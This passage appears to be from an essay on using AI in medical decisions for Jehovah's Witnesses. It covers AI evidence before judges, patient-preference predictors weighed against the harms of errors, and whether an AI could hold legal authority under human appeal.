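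This calculation changes if the mistakes aren't independent. An AI that learned from doctors' records may repeat their errors, so the judge should be less reassured when it agrees with a doctor. The judge should also find out what information each had. A forecast for Child B in Scotland that left out his two earlier recoveries without a transfusion would be less useful than the opinion of a doctor who had treated him.

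Even an excellent AI can't make up for false information. If the anesthetists in Madrid had sent their inaccurate fax about Rosa Pindo Mulla to an AI that had no access to her records, it would have started from the same mistake as the duty judge. Parents therefore need to see what the doctors entered, learn how accurate the AI has been with children like theirs, and be able to call their own expert. The judge should take the AI's evidence seriously but doesn't have to follow it, because the law gives the judge the decision.

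### Predicting what an unconscious Witness would have wanted

When a patient can't speak and has left no clear instructions, doctors often ask her family what she would have chosen. Relatives get this wrong in a third or more of cases, according to a review that Wilkinson and colleagues cite. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues proposed training a language model on the patient's emails, medical records and questionnaire answers. Doctors and relatives could then ask it what she would have wanted.

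Early results are encouraging. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that other researchers built using somewhat different methods. It predicted patients' preferences with up to 70.6 percent accuracy, which is at least as good as typical estimates of relatives' accuracy.

Neither proposal was designed for Witnesses, but an unconscious Witness with an old card is the kind of patient whose wishes doctors need to know. Suppose 1,000 such patients are bleeding, all with cards from 2024, and 600 of them would still refuse red cells. Suppose also that half of those who don't receive blood will die, and all who do will live.

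| Rule | Transfused against their wishes | Wanted blood but died without it |
|---|---|---|
| Transfuse everyone | 600 | 0 |
| Follow a predictor that is right 70% of the time | 180 | 60 |
| Follow a predictor that is right 95% of the time | 30 | 10 |
| Transfuse nobody | 0 | 200 |

Compared with transfusing everyone, the weaker predictor spares 420 people an unwanted transfusion but results in the deaths of 60 who wanted to live. Most doctors would find that unacceptable. The better one spares 570 people but results in ten deaths, which is a harder choice. A devout Witness might accept that risk for herself, while someone who had quietly stopped believing in the blood rule would be horrified. No improvement in the software could determine how many unwanted transfusions are as bad as one death.

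Predictors may also be less accurate for Witnesses than for other patients. Almost everything a Witness wrote about red cells before 18 September 2026 reflects the old rule. Critics of Earp and colleagues' proposal also object that people present an edited version of themselves online. Witnesses who doubted the doctrine had an unusually strong reason to hide their doubts, because other members might have shunned them. A model trained on their messages could easily overestimate how firmly they believed the doctrine.

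Earp and colleagues think the software should predict which treatment best fits the patient's deeper values, even if she would have chosen something else out of fear. They give the example of a patient too afraid of needles to accept medicine through a drip. This makes sense for that patient, but it is risky for Witnesses. If a woman would have refused blood only to avoid losing her family, the software might treat her fear as an obstacle to what she really wanted and recommend the transfusion, or it might count her family among her deepest values and recommend against it. The designers would have to choose between these two readings.

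A doctor may treat an AI's prediction as evidence of what the patient wanted, just as she might treat the word of the patient's sister. But a prediction that the patient would refuse blood isn't a refusal, so if doctors have no other evidence, they should still give the patient blood. They also shouldn't override a valid refusal because an AI predicts that the patient would accept blood, since Lord Donaldson's ruling in *Re T* forbids overriding a valid refusal.

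The patient could give the prediction more weight by asking for it in advance. Earp and colleagues want its use to be voluntary wherever possible. If a competent Witness signed a document telling doctors to follow the software, the doctors would be deferring to her rather than to the software, although courts might not accept such an indirect refusal.

More simply, the software could draft a new advance directive while she can still correct it. Earp and colleagues welcome this suggestion from other researchers. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* likewise favors tools that help people choose over tools that guess what they would choose. Many Witnesses' cards are now out of date, so an AI could help most by asking them whether they still want to refuse red cells.

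### Could an AI have authority?

Estlund and Raz wrote about human authority, but their arguments also apply to AI. On Raz's theory, if an AI chose drug doses more accurately than a doctor, it could have authority over her dosing decisions, because getting the dose right matters more than who chooses it.

The argument about parents can extend to government, because ministers and voters make decisions for other people too. Suppose an AI could reliably predict which of two health policies would prevent more deaths. A minister who rejected its forecast because of a vague feeling would be failing the people she was supposed to protect. Refusing to use such an AI might even become negligent, as a doctor today may be negligent if she refuses to order a routine blood test.

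An AI's clearly better judgment is a strong reason to use its advice, but it doesn't give the AI a right to rule. The question "What makes you boss?" applies to software as much as to a surgeon. A better AI doesn't create a competence gap either, because ordinary adults don't become less able to run their own lives when a machine could do it better.

Political choices also depend on values that the AI's track record can't test. A forecast of how many lives a lockdown would save doesn't determine how much freedom people should give up to save them. Somebody also has to train and maintain the AI, and if its decisions were binding, the company or ministry that controlled it would have the kind of one-sided power over citizens that worries Estlund.

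A legislature could still give an AI a limited role, such as deciding on emergency transfusions when no judge is available. This might sometimes work better than the present system. The Madrid judge took an hour to decide, while software connected to the national register could have found Pindo Mulla's written refusal within seconds. The AI's authority would come from the law, as a judge's does, and the legislature could take it away. Patients and parents would need a quick appeal to a human judge, especially when the AI had authorized a treatment they refused.
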